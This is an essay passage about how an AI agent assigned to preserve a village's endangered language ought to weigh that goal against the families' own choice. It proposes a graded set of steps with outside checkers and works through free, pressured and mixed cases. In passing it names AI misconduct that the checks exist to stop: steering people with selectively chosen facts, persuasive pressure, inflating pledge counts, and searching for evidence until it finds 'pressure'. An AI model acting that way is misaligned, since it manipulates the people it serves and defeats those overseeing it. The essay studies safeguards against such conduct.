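AI developers' published principles cover only parts of this problem. Anthropic's document for its Claude models lists both diversity of views and self-determination as values but doesn't rank them. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by emphasizing some facts and leaving out others.

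Both documents would count against a hidden campaign in the village. Anthropic's comes closer to treating cultural diversity as something an AI should care about, while the OpenAI rule protects the individual user's freedom to make up her own mind. But a preservation objective would arguably be the designer's agenda rather than the model's, so it isn't clear that the OpenAI rule forbids it. Neither document appears to explain what a model should do when protecting diversity conflicts with respecting a community's decision.

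There also appears to be no published experiment on how AI models respond to a community that wants to give up a practice. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same interviews from the same village, telling it in half the runs to keep the language in use and in the other half to carry out the villagers' decision. They could then compare how often it concludes that the villagers were pressured. They could also change only the village's wealth, to see whether the model believes a refusal more readily when the village is rich. These experiments would produce only scores, and Orlowski and colleagues also call for ethnographic study of how people from the culture concerned interpret what a model says.

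### A graded response

Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. A designer could aim for the same by giving the agent a set of possible steps and requiring more justification the more a step acts on people who haven't asked for it. This proposal is an inference from the arguments about human preservers and the research on AI, and nobody has tested it.

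| Step | What the agent must show first | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what people want | That it has disclosed its goal | The villagers |
| Inform | That each claim is true and the selection is fair | An outside reader with no stake in the result |
| Help people coordinate | That enough of them privately want a shared result | The families who would take part |
| Reduce penalties | That the penalties exist, and that it has authority to act on them | An independent panel, and whoever runs the institution |
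| Offer a record | That the speakers agree to the recording and its terms | The speakers |
| Support those who want to continue | That they have asked, and that nobody else has to take part | The families who asked |
| Stop | Nothing | Nobody |

The agent needn't take these steps in order. It should offer to record elderly speakers in the first month, because they may die before anyone settles whether the parents were under pressure.

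The agent should ask each family in private whether they want to teach their children the language, and whether they would want to if most other families did. It should then leave the subject alone until a date it has announced in advance, or until the family raises it, because repeated asking would pressure them to keep the language.

Informing parents needs a strict check, even though it sounds harmless, because the AI systems in the persuasion experiments beat the debaters by providing information. The outside reader should see everything the agent plans to tell parents, including the facts that count against teaching the language, and should be able to remove a true statement if selecting it would mislead parents. Short messages at a human pace would be a sensible default.

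If the agent organizes pledges to keep a practice, it should also organize pledges, on the same terms, for people who want to end one together. It should let the families count the pledges themselves, perhaps by opening sealed envelopes at a meeting, so that it can't inflate the number.

The agent most needs someone else's judgment when reducing penalties. The ministry that runs the school would be a poor judge of whether the school had caused the shift, because the ministry would have an interest in clearing the school. A linguist who hoped to study the language would have the opposite interest, and the village elders might have their own reasons to blame outsiders. A better panel might combine people the families choose with someone from another community that has lived through a language shift. The panel should decide what would count as pressure before the agent gathers any evidence,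 so that the agent can't keep searching until it finds something to call pressure. The families should be able to see and correct what the agent reports about them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the people a decision affects most could have a veto or extra weight, and that in serious disagreements all the weight might go to whoever objects most strongly. A veto makes sense for the parents, because keeping the language would depend on their work. Giving all the weight to the strongest objection would be riskier, because a grandmother might mind losing the language more than any parent minds the lessons, and she could then decide how every family in the village spoke.

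Even after the panel has found pressure, the agent may act only with permission from someone with authority. It may provide interpreters at the clinic if the health ministry invites it to. If the ministry refuses, the agent can publish the panel's finding with the families' permission, but it can't take over the appointments system. It needs much less permission to fix its own faults. If its homework help is worse in the old language than in the national one, it should improve the help or tell people about the gap, whether or not anyone has found pressure.

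Habdank offers a reason to make a record even when nobody can ask the people it might benefit. He proposes that when an AI can't learn someone's choice because she is unconscious or too young, it should act to keep her able to choose, since she can refuse help later but can't reverse her own death. Applied to the villagers' great-grandchildren, this reasoning supports recording willing speakers, because the descendants can ignore the recordings. It doesn't support compulsory lessons, because the AI can ask the children's parents now.

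The agent should stop without requiring proof, because the villagers shouldn't have to justify wanting to be left alone. It should end its campaign, its reminders and any payments, but keep the archive working and answer anyone who comes to it. It should start again only if the bearers invite it, not because it has a new theory about why they refused.

### A free, a pressured and a mixed case

In the free case, the village has a good school and a clinic with polite staff, and the parents know that children can learn two languages. The agent asks its two questions, and only eight of the 50 families would teach the language even if others did. The panel finds no penalties that matter. The agent teaches the eight families' children, records the grandparents who are willing and stops approaching the other 42 families. It doesn't hold film evenings to make the language more likely to survive.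 The language may end with those eight children, or they may marry each other and pass it on.

In the pressured case, nurses mock anyone with the old accent, and a teacher has told parents that the language will hold their children back. Most families say in private that they would teach it if the town treated it decently. The panel finds pressure, the health ministry authorizes interpreters and a complaints procedure, and the school's head corrects the teacher's advice. The agent says that it will ask again in three years, after families have had time to see whether the clinic has changed. It doesn't tell the parents that their choice was invalid or enrol their children. If enough families then want to teach the language, it can help them start together. If they still don't, it accepts the answer, even though some might have answered differently if nobody had ever mocked them.

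The three-year wait is a guess. After a shorter wait, the answer might only reflect the parents' old fear of the clinic, and during a longer one, another group of the village's children would grow up without the language. The agent should fix the date before it knows which answer it will get, or it may keep extending the wait until the result suits it.

The Totonac villages in Mexico are a real mixed case because contempt, a mistaken belief about bilingual children and the need for work after coffee prices fell all pushed parents toward Spanish. An agent in Patla in 2003 could have corrected the mistaken belief and perhaps helped change how teachers spoke about Totonac, but it couldn't have raised the price of coffee. If a panel had been asked whether the shift was freely chosen, it would probably have said it couldn't tell.

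The graded response can differ between families in the same community. The mother of eight who regretted not teaching her children Totonac might have welcomed lessons for them or for her grandchildren. The mother who was pleased by her youngest child's first Spanish words had asked for nothing, so the agent should have told her that he could learn both languages and then left her alone. Contempt at school was worth reducing whatever either woman decided, because children shouldn't have to put up with it, whatever language they speak. When the evidence is this mixed, the agent can work to reduce the penalties as if pressure had caused the lapse, while still respecting each family's refusal as if it were a free choice.

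### Does deference complete the injustice?

A critic could say that this lets the people who attacked a culture win. Suppose a government ran schools that punished children for speaking their language, and closed them after sixty years. The former pupils, now parents, tell the agent that they don't want lessons in the language. If the agent accepts their answer, it finishes what the schools began. The government gets the single language it wanted and can cite the parents' consent. On this view, a preference should have no authority if an injustice produced it.

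The critic is right that inaction isn't neutral here. An agent that measured its influence against what would happen without it would treat the effects of the schools as the village's natural course. But the graded response still allows the agent to act against any remaining contempt, help families who want the language back, pay speakers for their time making a record, and publish what the schools did. The government also owes the villagers compensation whether or not they want lessons, and money that a family spends on a nursing course still counts as compensation.

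Overriding the parents would also repeat part of the original wrong. The schools took away families' power to decide how to raise their children, and a compulsory program in the old language would do so again, though with better intentions. The same people would be harmed twice, first as pupils and then as parents. Their history gives them good reason to be wary of outsiders with plans for their children.

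Deferring to the parents won't save every language. Some former pupils would have kept theirs if nobody had hit them for speaking it, and the last fluent speakers may die before the fear wears off. A harsher agent might have produced a new generation of speakers in time, and some of those children would have been grateful. If the agent defers and the language ends, the government's violence will have succeeded in part. The agent can make sure that this is recorded and that the parents' refusal isn't listed as the cause.
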